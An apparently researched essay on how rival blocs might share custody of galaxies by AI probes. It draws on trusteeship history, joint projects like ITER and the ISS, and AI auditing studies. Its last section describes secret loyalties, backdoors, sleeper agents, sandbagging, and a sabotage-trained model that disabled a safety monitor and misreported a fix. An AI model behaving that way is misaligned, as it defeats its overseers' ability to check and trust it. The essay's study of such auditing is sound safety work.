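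The United States captured Japan's mandated islands in 1944 and 1945, and in 1947 it began administering them as the only strategic trust territory. The trust agreement let it build bases, close areas for security reasons, and decide how far UN reporting and visits applied in those areas. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it could also veto any change in its own supervision.

In 1946 an American officer asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave temporarily so that the navy could test atomic bombs, telling them the tests were for the good of mankind. By 1958 the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands, all but the first two under the trusteeship. The largest, in March 1954, was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and dropped fallout on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik.

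In April 1954, Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN to stop the US nuclear tests on their islands. The Trusteeship Council considered the petition, voted down a call to end the tests and asked the United States to take more precautions. The petition process worked as the Charter intended, but the tests continued for four more years. A 1986 settlement provided $150 million in compensation. A tribunal created under it later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

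The officer at Bikini justified the tests by appealing to everyone's interests over those of the people who were supposed to own the island. If Bloc A held a galaxy in trust for "humanity", it could similarly defend almost any use of it as being for the general good, particularly if the agreement never said who the beneficiaries were.

### Trusts that ended in self-government

Western Samoa allows a rough comparison of the two systems, because New Zealand was the trustee under both. In the late 1920s most Samoans supported a protest movement, the Mau, and thousands signed a petition to the League. A Mau leader travelled to Geneva, but the Mandates Commission declined to hear him and largely sided with New Zealand. In December 1929 police in Apia fired on a Mau procession and killed a paramount chief and several others.

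After the war, Samoan leaders petitioned again, this time to the UN, and asked for self-government. A UN mission visited in 1947 and recommended substantial steps towards it. The territory became independent on 1 January 1962, after a UN-supervised vote. Better supervision only partly explains this outcome, because New Zealand had also elected a more sympathetic government in 1935 and colonial empires were breaking up everywhere.

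Tanganyika had less trouble. In 1954 a visiting mission suggested that it could govern itself within 20 to 25 years, and Britain rejected the timetable as too fast. Julius Nyerere, who led the main nationalist party, argued for independence before the Trusteeship Council in 1955. Tanganyika became independent under his leadership in December 1961, much earlier than the mission had suggested.

Somaliland was the only trust territory that started with a fixed end date. The General Assembly gave Italy ten years to run the territory and put a small advisory council of other countries in the capital, Mogadishu, to watch its administration. Somaliland became independent in July 1960, five months early.

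The islands under American trusteeship split up. The Northern Marianas voted in 1975 to become part of the United States, while the Marshall Islands and Micronesia became self-governing in 1986. Palau took longer because its constitution required a three-quarters majority to admit nuclear weapons, which its agreement with the United States would have allowed. Palauans voted on the agreement seven times between 1983 and 1990, and each time a majority approved it but fewer than three-quarters did. They then lowered the threshold, accepted the agreement in 1993 and became independent on 1 October 1994, the last trust territory to do so.

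The three new states hold title to their territory, but the United States, their former trustee, can still keep other countries' armed forces out. They gave it that right in return for money and defence. Bloc B might face a similar offer from a custodian that had grown used to its position.

### Why some trustees let go

| Territory and trustee | Inspection on site | Deadline | Outside court | Trustee's own stake | How it ended |
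|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South West Africa (South Africa) | None | None | Four advisory opinions and a failed lawsuit | Farmland, diamonds, uranium, a military buffer | Independence in 1990, after a war |
| Pacific islands (Japan) | None | None | Never asked | Naval position, sugar, land for settlers | Defeat in war |
| Nauru (Australia, Britain, New Zealand) | Visits from 1950 | None | A claim after independence | Cheap fertiliser | Independence in 1968, with a third of the island mined |
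| Pacific islands (United States) | Visits, but not as of right in closed areas | None | None before the trust ended | Bases and weapons tests | Separate settlements, 1986 to 1994 |
| Western Samoa (New Zealand) | Visits from 1947 | None | None | Small | Independence in 1962 |
| Tanganyika (Britain) | Visits from 1948 | Proposed and rejected | None | Modest | Independence in 1961 |
| Somaliland (Italy) | A resident council | Ten years | None | Small | Independence in 1960 |

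The trustee's own stake explains the outcomes better than anything else in the table. Trustees with little to gain left fairly promptly, with or without a court. Visits and petitions made trustees that wanted the minerals or the harbours behave somewhat better but did not make them leave. Seven cases cannot prove this, and other things were changing at the same time. Tanganyika's neighbours Uganda and Kenya were ordinary British colonies and became independent only one and two years later, so trust status cannot have made much difference to when Tanganyika became independent.

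Australia held New Guinea as a trust territory and neighbouring Papua as its own possession. They became independent as one country in 1975. Because Australia had governed them together from 1949, their shared outcome could mean either that trusteeship made no difference or that New Guinea's trust status also hastened Papua's independence.

Courts had the worst record. They moved slowly and could not enforce their decisions, although they denied South Africa a legal title. Deadlines did better, but the evidence comes from one territory that its trustee had little reason to keep. A deadline has an advantage for probes, because a machine can be built to stop guarding on a fixed date without anyone's goodwill.

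A deadline also does not settle who takes over. In Palestine, Britain promised both to help establish a national home for the Jewish people and to protect the rights of the Arab majority, but it never reconciled the two promises. In 1947 Britain announced that it would leave, and the General Assembly recommended dividing the territory. Jewish leaders accepted the plan, Arab leaders rejected it, and Britain refused to enforce it without the agreement of both. The mandate ended in May 1948 in the middle of a war. Similarly, if the blocs had not agreed on a division by the time their probes stood down, the galaxies would be open to whoever moved first.

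### Annexation in disguise, or publicity that tied the trustees' hands

Historians disagree about how to characterise the system. The legal scholar Antony Anghie argues in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) that it continued colonial rule, with management replacing open conquest. In his account, the League's experts collected information on labour, health and trade, and used it to fit the territories into a world economy run by others. As a result, the inhabitants eventually received a weaker sovereignty than European states had. Iraq, for example, became formally independent in 1932, but Britain kept air bases there and a foreign consortium still controlled the oil.

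Susan Pedersen, a historian of the British Empire, used the League's archives to reach a different conclusion in *The Guardians* (2015). She argues that the system mattered because officials had to defend their rule in public every year, in the language of trusteeship, before critics from other countries. Petitioners learned that language and used it, mostly without success at the time. The constant argument about who was sovereign made annexation harder to justify. Pedersen does not claim that the trustees governed better than colonial powers elsewhere, or that they meant to bring about independence.

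Anghie and Pedersen disagree less than the labels suggest, because Anghie mainly asks who benefited and Pedersen asks what the arguments led to. Later history partly supports both. Nauru fits Anghie's account well, since it supplied three countries with cheap fertiliser for decades while under a trust with regular reports and inspections. The events of 1946 fit Pedersen's, since South Africa felt it had to ask permission to annex a territory it already controlled, and the General Assembly felt able to refuse. A year earlier, Chapter XI of the United Nations Charter had applied the words "sacred trust" to every colony, including those never placed under supervision.

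Publicity worked slowly, and only on governments that cared what other governments thought. Japan left the League when the criticism became uncomfortable. Publicity also depends on information, and no report could ever come back from most of the galaxies, so critics could question Bloc A only about its design, before launch.

### A trust with nobody living in it

In all these territories, residents did much of the enforcing. Samoans marched, Nauruans sued, and SWAPO fought for more than twenty years. Supervisors learned where to look even from petitions that failed. An empty galaxy has no residents to object, so a custodian could break its rules there for a million years without provoking a complaint. South Africa held a populated country for four decades after it stopped reporting, so a probe with no witnesses could presumably hold a galaxy for much longer.

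Because space is uninhabited, a trust there would also avoid much of what was worst about the mandates. No one would be there to be shot for demonstrating or moved off an atoll, and nobody would have to decide whether a people was "ready" for self-government. Bloc B, as a beneficiary, can also refuse to sign, whereas the Nauruans in 1919 had no army, no diplomats and no seat at the conference. Before launch, Bloc B's position is much stronger than that of any mandated people, though afterwards it is probably weaker.

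The motives also differ. Nobody can ship resources home from another galaxy, so the temptation that led to Nauru's ruin by phosphate mining hardly applies. Elsewhere in the Pacific, the temptation was to keep a rival out, which is also the purpose of a custodial probe. The power that sends the probes may come to think, as Japan and the United States both did of their Pacific islands, that the place is too important to its security to give up.

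Settlement would be the easiest way for a trust over empty space to go wrong. In 1971 South Africa offered to hold a vote among the inhabitants on whether it should stay, and the Court declined. The Northern Marianas did vote, and the trustee gained territory with the voters' consent. If Bloc A's probes began building homes or running digital minds in a galaxy, the population would soon consist of whoever Bloc A had put there, and they would vote in Bloc A's favor. Bloc B would need the agreement to define the beneficiaries before launch, in a way that does not depend on who lives in the galaxy later, and to ban all settlement during custody, including by the custodian.

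The mandate and trusteeship systems together lasted 75 years, less than the century that Bloc A proposes. In that time one trustee, Japan, left the League, the League dissolved after 26 years, and a world war changed who held the islands Japan administered. The mandates outlived the League because a successor happened to exist and its court was willing to treat the trustees' duties as continuing. The court first gave that opinion more than four years after the League's last meeting.

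The Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month after Palau's independence, but it still formally exists. In 1997 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, proposed turning it into a forum for looking after areas that all states share, including outer space. Governments did not take up the idea, and in 2005 they agreed that the Charter should no longer mention the Council.

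## Whether joint construction gives joint control: CERN, ITER and the International Space Station

Bloc B could use its leverage before launch to insist on helping to build the probes. States have built large machines together before. The four projects below divided costs, votes and parts in different ways, and each included a partner that later became unwelcome or was much stronger than the rest.

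| Project | Who pays | Who votes | Who owns the parts | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN (particle physics) | Members, by national income | One state, one vote | CERN | Auditors whom the members appoint |
| ITER (fusion) | The EU almost half, six others about 9% each | All must agree on major questions; otherwise votes follow contributions | The ITER Organization, then France | An audit board, an outside assessor and the French nuclear regulator |
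| International Space Station | Each partner, for its own modules | Consensus, under American leadership | Whoever supplied them | Partners exchange safety data |
| Intelsat (satellites), 1964–1973 | Members, by expected use | Votes follow expected use, so the US had over half | The members jointly | Members receive the technical data |

### CERN and a partner without a vote

CERN, near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle accelerator. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote, although rich members pay many times as much as poor ones. Most decisions need a simple majority, but approving a major new programme requires the votes of two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

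CERN's convention also rules out "work for military requirements" and requires the organization to publish its results, so a state that seized the laboratory would gain few secrets. These rules would be hard to apply to custodial probes, because the probes may carry weapons and publishing their designs would help a rival find their weak points.

Russia was never a member of CERN, but it had observer status from 1991 and supplied parts for the accelerator under a 1996 protocol, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at the laboratory, as Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports. One of the detectors contained brass from more than a million old Soviet naval shell casings.

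CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. According to CERN (2023), its cooperation agreement with Russia ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. In December 2023 the council decided to let it lapse. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). Russia had no vote on the decision, and the agreement ended on 30 November 2024.

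The remaining partners took on 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment. They had more than two years to learn the Russian teams' work, and CERN's research director told Physics Today that he thought they had succeeded in most cases. The break was incomplete because an international institute near Moscow, which gets nearly 80% of its budget from Russia, kept its own agreement with CERN.

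If Bloc B only supplied parts to Bloc A's project, it would be in Russia's position, with its work still in the machine after its engineers had gone home. CERN's members had an unusually strong reason to end the relationship, so the case is poor evidence that partners usually push each other out. But it shows that two years can be enough to replace a major contributor.

### ITER and the power to refuse

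ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France that seven members are building to test whether fusion could be a practical source of energy. The European Union pays almost half the cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States share the rest equally, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The members contribute mostly by supplying parts. European firms made five of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel, and South Korean firms made the other four. South Korea was originally to make only two, but took over two of Europe's in 2016.

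Members like this arrangement because their own industries get the work and learn from it. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) also obliges them to share what they learn. A member that invents something for ITER must let the others use it in public fusion research, permanently and free of charge.

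The sharing rules are much weaker for secrets that a supplier already had. The ITER Organization must receive the ones it needs to run and repair the reactor. The other members get only the supplier's "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished part, and no member has to break its own export-control laws. Under a similar clause, Bloc B could build half of a probe without learning how the other half worked.

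Building this way has been slow. The members signed the agreement in 2006 and expected the reactor to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2018, but later moved that date to 2025. Under the schedule that ITER's management proposed in 2024, research starts in 2034, the magnets reach full energy in 2036, and the main fusion experiments begin in 2039, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The French regulator briefly stopped assembly in 2022 over radiation shielding, but ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* attributes the delay mainly to the pandemic and repairs to faulty components. It adds that nobody knows the project's exact cost, because members need not publish what they spend on most parts.

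Work has since gone better. ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of the new schedule and under budget. The last large component arrived in October 2026, and in late November workers installed the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core. The other two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

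A delay like ITER's, from a 2025 start date to 2034, would matter little for custody if nobody else could launch, because nine years would lose about 27 galaxies out of 20 billion. If a third party were getting ready to launch, the same delay could lose nearly everything.

Russia has kept its place in ITER despite European sanctions (Euronews, *Europe has cut ties with Russia*, 2026). All seven members attended the council meeting in June 2026 (ITER, 2026). A Russian institute has agreed to send engineers to France until 2031 to set up the switching equipment it built, although one of its managers told RusCable that sanctions had made the negotiations long and hard (*АО «НИИЭФА» заключило соглашение с международной организацией ИТЭР о начале работ*, 2026). The head of Russia's Kurchatov Institute expects Russians to take several management posts at ITER (ПРАЙМ, *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой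 структуре международного реактора ИТЭР*, 2026).

ITER's legal difference from CERN probably helps explain this. Russia is a full member of ITER, and the agreement has no clause for expelling members. Members must agree unanimously to choose the director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit new members, so Russia can block any of these decisions. Russian engineers also know equipment that the reactor needs.

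The ITER agreement came into force in October 2007 and lasts 35 years, with the last five set aside for shutting the reactor down. Unless France agrees to a shorter shutdown, that phase would begin in 2037, two years before the main experiments. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but they must decide unanimously by October 2036. Any one of them could therefore block an extension or demand concessions in return for agreeing.

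Custody with an expiry date would have the same weakness. If both blocs had to renew it, either could end it by doing nothing, and the bloc better prepared to seize galaxies would have more reason to let it lapse.

Hosting the reactor also brings some control. Decisions on safety and licensing need the European Union's agreement as well as a vote, and when the experiments end, the ITER Organization will hand the reactor over to France. Bloc B should therefore care a great deal about the location of the factory that builds the probes.

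### Two halves of a space station

The International Space Station comes closest to giving rivals control of a machine that neither could easily run alone. Fifteen governments signed the present agreement in January 1998. Each partner registers the modules it supplies and keeps jurisdiction and control over them, while the United States leads the management of the station. Europe and Japan each keep 51% of the use of their own laboratories. They give 2.3% to Canada, which built the robot arm, and the rest to the United States in return for power, transport and other services. Russia keeps all the use of its own modules.

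The builder of an International Space Station module does not always control it. A Russian factory made Zarya, the first module, but the United States paid for and owns it. Partners exchange the data they need to fit the modules together and operate them safely, although none has to break its own export laws. Each partner judges for itself whether a proposed use of its module is peaceful. If a custody agreement had the same clause, Bloc A could certify its own weapons as peaceful.

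Joint ownership of the station has not meant joint command. In July 2021 a new Russian module, Nauka, fired its thrusters by mistake a few hours after docking and rotated the whole station about one and a half times. Controllers in Houston could not switch the thrusters off, because the module accepted direct commands only from Russian ground stations and none was in range. Other Russian engines had to counter the thrust until the firing stopped. A probe made of separately controlled halves could go wrong in the same way, with nobody there to correct it.

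The station's two main partners have depended on each other to run it. The American side supplies most of the electricity and the gyroscopes that hold the station steady, while the Russian side has supplied most of the engine power that keeps it in orbit. When the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, a Russian deputy prime minister suggested that American astronauts could reach the station by trampoline. In February 2022 the same official, by then head of the Russian space agency, asked who would stop the station from falling on America or Europe if cooperation ended. Neither side left, and later that year they resumed exchanging seats on each other's spacecraft.

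Mutual dependence probably helped the partnership survive, but each side has worked to reduce it. From 2011 to 2020 the United States could send astronauts up only on Russian craft, paying as much as about $90 million a seat. After that it could use an American company's capsule. American cargo ships have also been able to raise the station's orbit since 2022. NASA first planned to use Russian cargo craft to bring the station down at the end of its life, but in 2024 it hired SpaceX to build a vehicle to do this, under a contract worth up to $843 million.

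As of 2026, NASA plans to operate the station until 2030 and drop it into a remote part of the ocean in early 2031. Russia has committed only until 2028, and some American lawmakers want to keep the station until 2032. Any partner may leave on a year's notice. In a joint probe project, the party with more money and engineers would find substitutes for whatever the other supplied, though it might take years.

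The International Space Station partners never admitted China. Since 2011 an American law has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval. China completed its own station, Tiangong, in 2022. It might have built one anyway, but its exclusion left it with no reason to wait. An agreement between two blocs would give no protection against a third bloc that could build probes and was left out of it.

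### Intelsat and the only rockets

Intelsat, the satellite network that began under temporary agreements, had one dominant partner. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, based on international telephone traffic, and the United States began with 60.1%. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the rules kept the US share from falling below 50.5%, however many countries joined. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed.

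The smaller members did get some protection. On fourteen kinds of important decisions, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of its own, which it could not reach without some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay a launch but not stop it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

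In Intelsat, the ability to launch satellites mattered more than votes. The United States was the only member that had it, and from 1965 its policy barred launches from American soil of communications satellites that were not part of Intelsat. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. When France and Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie satellite in the 1970s, the United States agreed on condition that the satellite did not compete commercially with Intelsat. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979.

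The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. This is the most encouraging result for Bloc B, because a dominant partner accepted in advance that it would lose its dominance, and then lost it. Forethought explains that the United States expected its technological lead to shrink anyway. It cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite, and gave up later influence in return for a quick start.

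Bloc A's lead, by contrast, would grow once its probes were on their way and its industry was spreading through the Solar System. Forethought makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. The United States might be less willing to trade away its later influence if its dominance were increasing. Bloc A might still accept such a trade before it knew how large its lead would become.

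### What the four projects can show

Hostile states can build and run a complicated machine together, since Americans and Russians have shared the space station throughout the war in Ukraine. But taking part does not guarantee a say, as Russia's scientists at CERN found.

Four cases are too few to show how often joint projects stay joint. They are also all successes, because talks that collapsed left no machine to study. No partner could have used a particle collider to gain lasting power over the others, so each had much less to gain from cheating than Bloc A would.

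None of the projects built anything that permanently left its builders' control. CERN and ITER need electricity, repairs and visiting scientists, and the space station needs fuel and food every few months. Engineers could not reach Intelsat's satellites, but controllers could still command them, and the satellites wore out within years. Partners therefore kept dealing with one another, and each could withhold something the next time. The projects are useful evidence about the period before launch, but they provide almost none about how a partner behaves once it no longer needs the others.

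### Three ways to divide the work on probes

| Arrangement | What Bloc A could still do alone | What Bloc B keeps after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Each bloc makes different components | Copy Bloc B's components and launch without it | Nothing, unless the probes cannot be copied without its consent |
| Rival teams make complete probes | Keep every galaxy its own probes hold | Its own probes |
| Each bloc can veto the launch | Build a second launcher in secret | Nothing |

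Splitting the work by component resembles how ITER and the space station were built. Bloc A might build the launcher and the replicator while Bloc B builds the guidance system and the radio receiver. Bloc A then cannot launch without Bloc B's parts until it has substitutes, and how much this helps Bloc B depends on how quickly Bloc A could make them.

The earlier bargaining example, in which Bloc A's fallback was 60 out of 100 and Bloc B's was nothing, gives a rough measure. Let q be the chance that Bloc A could launch without Bloc B's help. Its fallback is then 60q, and

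A's share = 60q + ½(100 − 60q) = 50 + 30q.

If Bloc A had a 90% chance of copying the missing parts, it would still get 77. With a 10% chance, it would get 53.

Dividing the components between blocs is a particularly weak form of joint control when the machines can replicate themselves. A probe that can copy itself must carry the plans for every part, including Bloc B's, so Bloc A would need only one finished probe, or a good look inside one, to learn how to make them. Bloc B could install its parts last, under guard, but the dependence would still end at the first landing, because the probe's own factory would make both blocs' parts from then on. If Bloc A had written the factory's instructions, the first copy could leave out anything Bloc A disliked.

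Secrecy would protect Bloc B's parts from copying but would prevent Bloc A from checking them. ITER's rules allow some secrets for commercial reasons, and a hidden flaw there might damage a reactor. In a custodial probe, the same secrecy could conceal a part's loyalty to its builder.

Rival teams avoid this dependence because each bloc builds complete probes. This duplication is feasible because launching a fleet takes so little energy. Bloc B would gain its own fallback, and if its probes could hold as much as Bloc A's, the blocs would split the galaxies evenly.

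But Bloc B cannot build probes yet, and Bloc A would have to teach it. The United States gave Intelsat's members free access to the system's inventions but did not give Europe a rocket. Bloc A might likewise refuse to give a competitor the means to race. If the blocs sent their probes to guard separate galaxies, to keep two armed fleets apart, Bloc A could keep its half. Custody would then have become a provisional division that the joint body could hardly change.

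In a variant, every probe would carry two controllers, one from each bloc, and act only when they agreed. Bloc A could not direct the probe alone, but it could still block it by designing its controller to disagree. The default rule would apply whenever the controllers deadlocked, so Bloc A could gain by refusing to agree if that rule favoured it. The two controllers would also have to guard the factory, since a copy of the probe with only one controller would obey only that controller's bloc.

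A veto over launch is cheaper and needs less trust in Bloc B's engineers. But a veto that exists only in a treaty would stop only a partner that intended to obey the treaty. Intelsat's members could vote against a launch, but the United States owned the rockets. Bloc B would need a physical veto, meaning control of something the launcher cannot work without.

Dividing control of the electricity supply would be a poor safeguard. If Bloc B owned half of the collectors around the Sun and switched them off, Bloc A could still power the launch of the fusion-braked fleet in Armstrong and Sandberg's design in 12 hours instead of six. It would be better for each bloc to control half of the launcher's magnets, or for each bloc's staff to be able to shut down the whole launch site. Bloc A could still build another launcher, so inspectors would have to search the Solar System for one, but a launcher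 is large and therefore harder to hide than a stolen component.

Vetoes also let a partner hold out for more than its share. Both blocs would lose very few galaxies by waiting, so neither would be under much pressure to settle unless someone else was close to launching. With fifty partners instead of two, a single government could stall the project for decades. Intelsat dealt with this by lowering the voting requirement after 60 days, but Bloc B should not accept that rule if Bloc A could then proceed by paying a few small allies for their votes.

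Before launch, a physical veto looks like the strongest of the three arrangements, and it could be combined with paired controllers to protect Bloc B afterwards. But Bloc B could use the veto only once for each fleet. Before agreeing to a launch, it would need to know what the probes would do, and it could not learn that from building half of their parts.

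## Tests for hidden loyalties in AI systems before launch

Bloc B could try to learn what the probes would do by testing the AI that will run them. Bloc A has good reason to help find an ordinary bug, which would harm both blocs, but a hidden loyalty to Bloc A would harm only Bloc B. Since 2024, researchers have run similar experiments in which one team plants a secret in an AI model and another team looks for it. The searchers have often failed, even with models much less capable than a custodian would need to be.

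### What a hidden loyalty is

Researchers usually call a hidden loyalty in an AI system a secret loyalty. A system with one appears to work normally while it covertly advances the interests of one person or group, its principal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) traces the idea to a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which identified AI systems secretly loyal to an institution's leaders as a key risk factor for coups.

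*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats a secret loyalty as the most sophisticated way to subvert an AI. Cruder ways would also matter on a space probe.

| Kind of tampering | In an AI model on Earth | In a custodial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Favours one government's views in its answers | Reads every vague rule in Bloc A's favour |
| Backdoor | Writes insecure code when it meets a certain phrase | Opens the galaxy to whoever sends a certain signal |
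| Secret loyalty | Schemes for its principal whenever it sees a chance | Guards faithfully until Bloc B's settlers approach, then finds a reason to refuse them |

Banerjee and Aarne worry least about bias, because standard tests should reveal it. Bloc B might worry more, since an AI that slightly favours Bloc A in each vague case can easily seem to be using good judgement.

Someone other than Bloc A's government could plant a hidden loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne also list foreign spies, employees and AI systems that tamper with the training of their successors. They single out company executives, who can often override security controls and give a plausible reason for unusual access. If a few engineers made the probes loyal to themselves, both blocs would lose their galaxies, so Bloc A also has a reason to want thorough tests.

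### Why a simpler machine would not do

Bloc B could avoid most of this trouble if the probe ran on a short program that anyone could read. Such a program might be enough to run a clock and a radio receiver, but the probe also has to land on an asteroid that nobody has seen up close, mine it, repair itself and decide whether an approaching object is a comet or a rival. Engineers on Earth could not help, because a probe in Andromeda would wait about five million years for an answer to a question. Forethought asks for complete reliability from the on-site AI it proposes, the nightwatchman, but accepts that nobody can achieve this today.

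The less a custodian has to decide, the less intelligence it needs and the easier it is to test. This is another reason to prefer a few seeds with sensors over armed probes around every star.

### Why the tests have to come before launch

A company that finds a fault in its AI can withdraw it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese spies tampering with a popular coding assistant in 2028, so that it writes flawed software for American users. The company finds out nine months later and can still replace the assistant, though the country has to rewrite years' worth of code. A disloyal probe in another galaxy could ignore Bloc B's order to shut down. From most of the galaxies that fast probes could reach, news of the disloyalty would never arrive.

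Banerjee and Aarne recommend four kinds of defence. Developers should secure the computers on which they build the AI, check its training data, and test the finished model. They should also use "AI control", which means assuming the model may still be disloyal, and restricting and monitoring it while it works. Bloc B loses this last defence at launch unless a second AI on the probe does the monitoring, and Bloc B would then have to test that AI too.

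Unless a rival was getting ready to launch, the blocs could at least take their time, since they would lose only about 30 galaxies by testing for ten more years. The auditors in the experiments below had between two hours and a few weeks.

### How auditors have done against planted secrets

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in their input. According to Lamerton and Roger, safety training did not reliably remove the triggered behaviour, and training the models on hostile prompts could hide it. Several of the same researchers then found that a simple statistical detector could identify these models from their internal activity. It remained unclear whether such a detector would work on a model trained to defeat it.

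In March 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams of people to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Under realistic conditions, simply asking the model never worked.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic therefore gave the same puzzle to AI agents. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to stick with their first idea, and when Anthropic ran many at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Success depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internals. Another of the company's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many conversations it produced. The 13% and 42% rates may overstate how capable the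 agents are, because Anthropic had also used the puzzle to develop them.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They produced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and could submit ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. On the group of models that was hardest to audit, its average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

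Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse than the best questioning tools, partly because the investigator struggled to pick out the useful signals. One tool that pushed the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

Lamerton and Roger tested something closer to Bloc B's fear. They trained an open model in three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that pointed that way. The models did this in about 70% of such conversations, and almost never for a different politician. The auditors tried five ways of questioning each model, with 30 answers for each. They found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or even when they knew which kind of user triggered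 it. Once they knew the politician's name, they detected the loyalty in 0% to 17% of answers, depending on the model and the technique.

Bloc B starts with the most useful of these clues because it already suspects Bloc A. It could ask the AI the same question twice, swapping the names of the blocs, and compare the answers. Lamerton and Roger made a similar comparison when the auditors already knew both the politician and the trigger. Their techniques elicited loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% for four other politicians. Auditors need this kind of comparison because leading questions can make a model with no hidden loyalty appear to have one. An automated auditor elicited loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest untouched model in 70% of its most heavily prompted tests.

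But "Bloc A" might mean a minister, a company or a handful of engineers. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal in every plausible situation, with about 20 audits for each pairing. Fifty principals and a thousand situations would take a million audits. They consider this prohibitively expensive, though a bloc that could launch an intergalactic fleet could probably afford it. Listing the situations would be harder, because nobody knows what a probe will meet.

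Auditors can also see disloyalty where there is none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models for auditors to classify. Two "sandbagged", or hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were honest but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed a sandbagger and accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they got two right, while tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average.

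The extra training still made the sandbagging models show their full ability at a task after a single correct example of it. Honest models sometimes improved too, so the auditors could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. Bloc B could give every candidate this training without deciding which ones needed it. However, examples of other tasks did not have the same effect, and Bloc B cannot write examples of every task a probe will face.

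The auditors did best against models that made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly. In one conversation, the auditor asked the most blatant saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for, then reported that it had fixed the fault.

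The automated auditor working alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging its scores over thousands of conversations hid it. A custodian might act disloyally even more rarely, so Bloc B's auditors should read the strangest conversations themselves. They should also choose their own AI assistants, because a custodian might easily pass an audit by an AI with the same principal.

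### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose Bloc B thinks there is a 10% chance that a design is disloyal. Its test catches 58% of disloyal designs, the best rate in the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, and wrongly flags 10% of loyal ones. The chance that a design is disloyal after it passes the test is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the original suspicion, s the share of disloyal designs the test catches and f the share of loyal designs it flags. The result is about 5%, so the test has only halved Bloc B's suspicion. If the test caught 22% of disloyal designs, a clean result would reduce the suspicion only to about 9%.

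A failed test would also be hard to interpret. With the same figures and the better test, a design that Bloc B flagged would have a 39% chance of being disloyal, so most of Bloc B's accusations would be false. If Bloc B rejected every design that looked odd, nothing might ever launch, and Bloc A could reasonably accuse it of stalling.

Repeating the test would help if each attempt had an independent chance of success. Five such tests that each caught 58% of disloyal designs would reduce the original 10% to about 0.25%. But if the tests share a blind spot, the later ones add very little. The blocs could measure their auditors' blind spots by planting loyalties in some copies of the AI and mixing them with untouched copies, though this would only show how well the auditors find the kinds of loyalties that somebody thought to plant.

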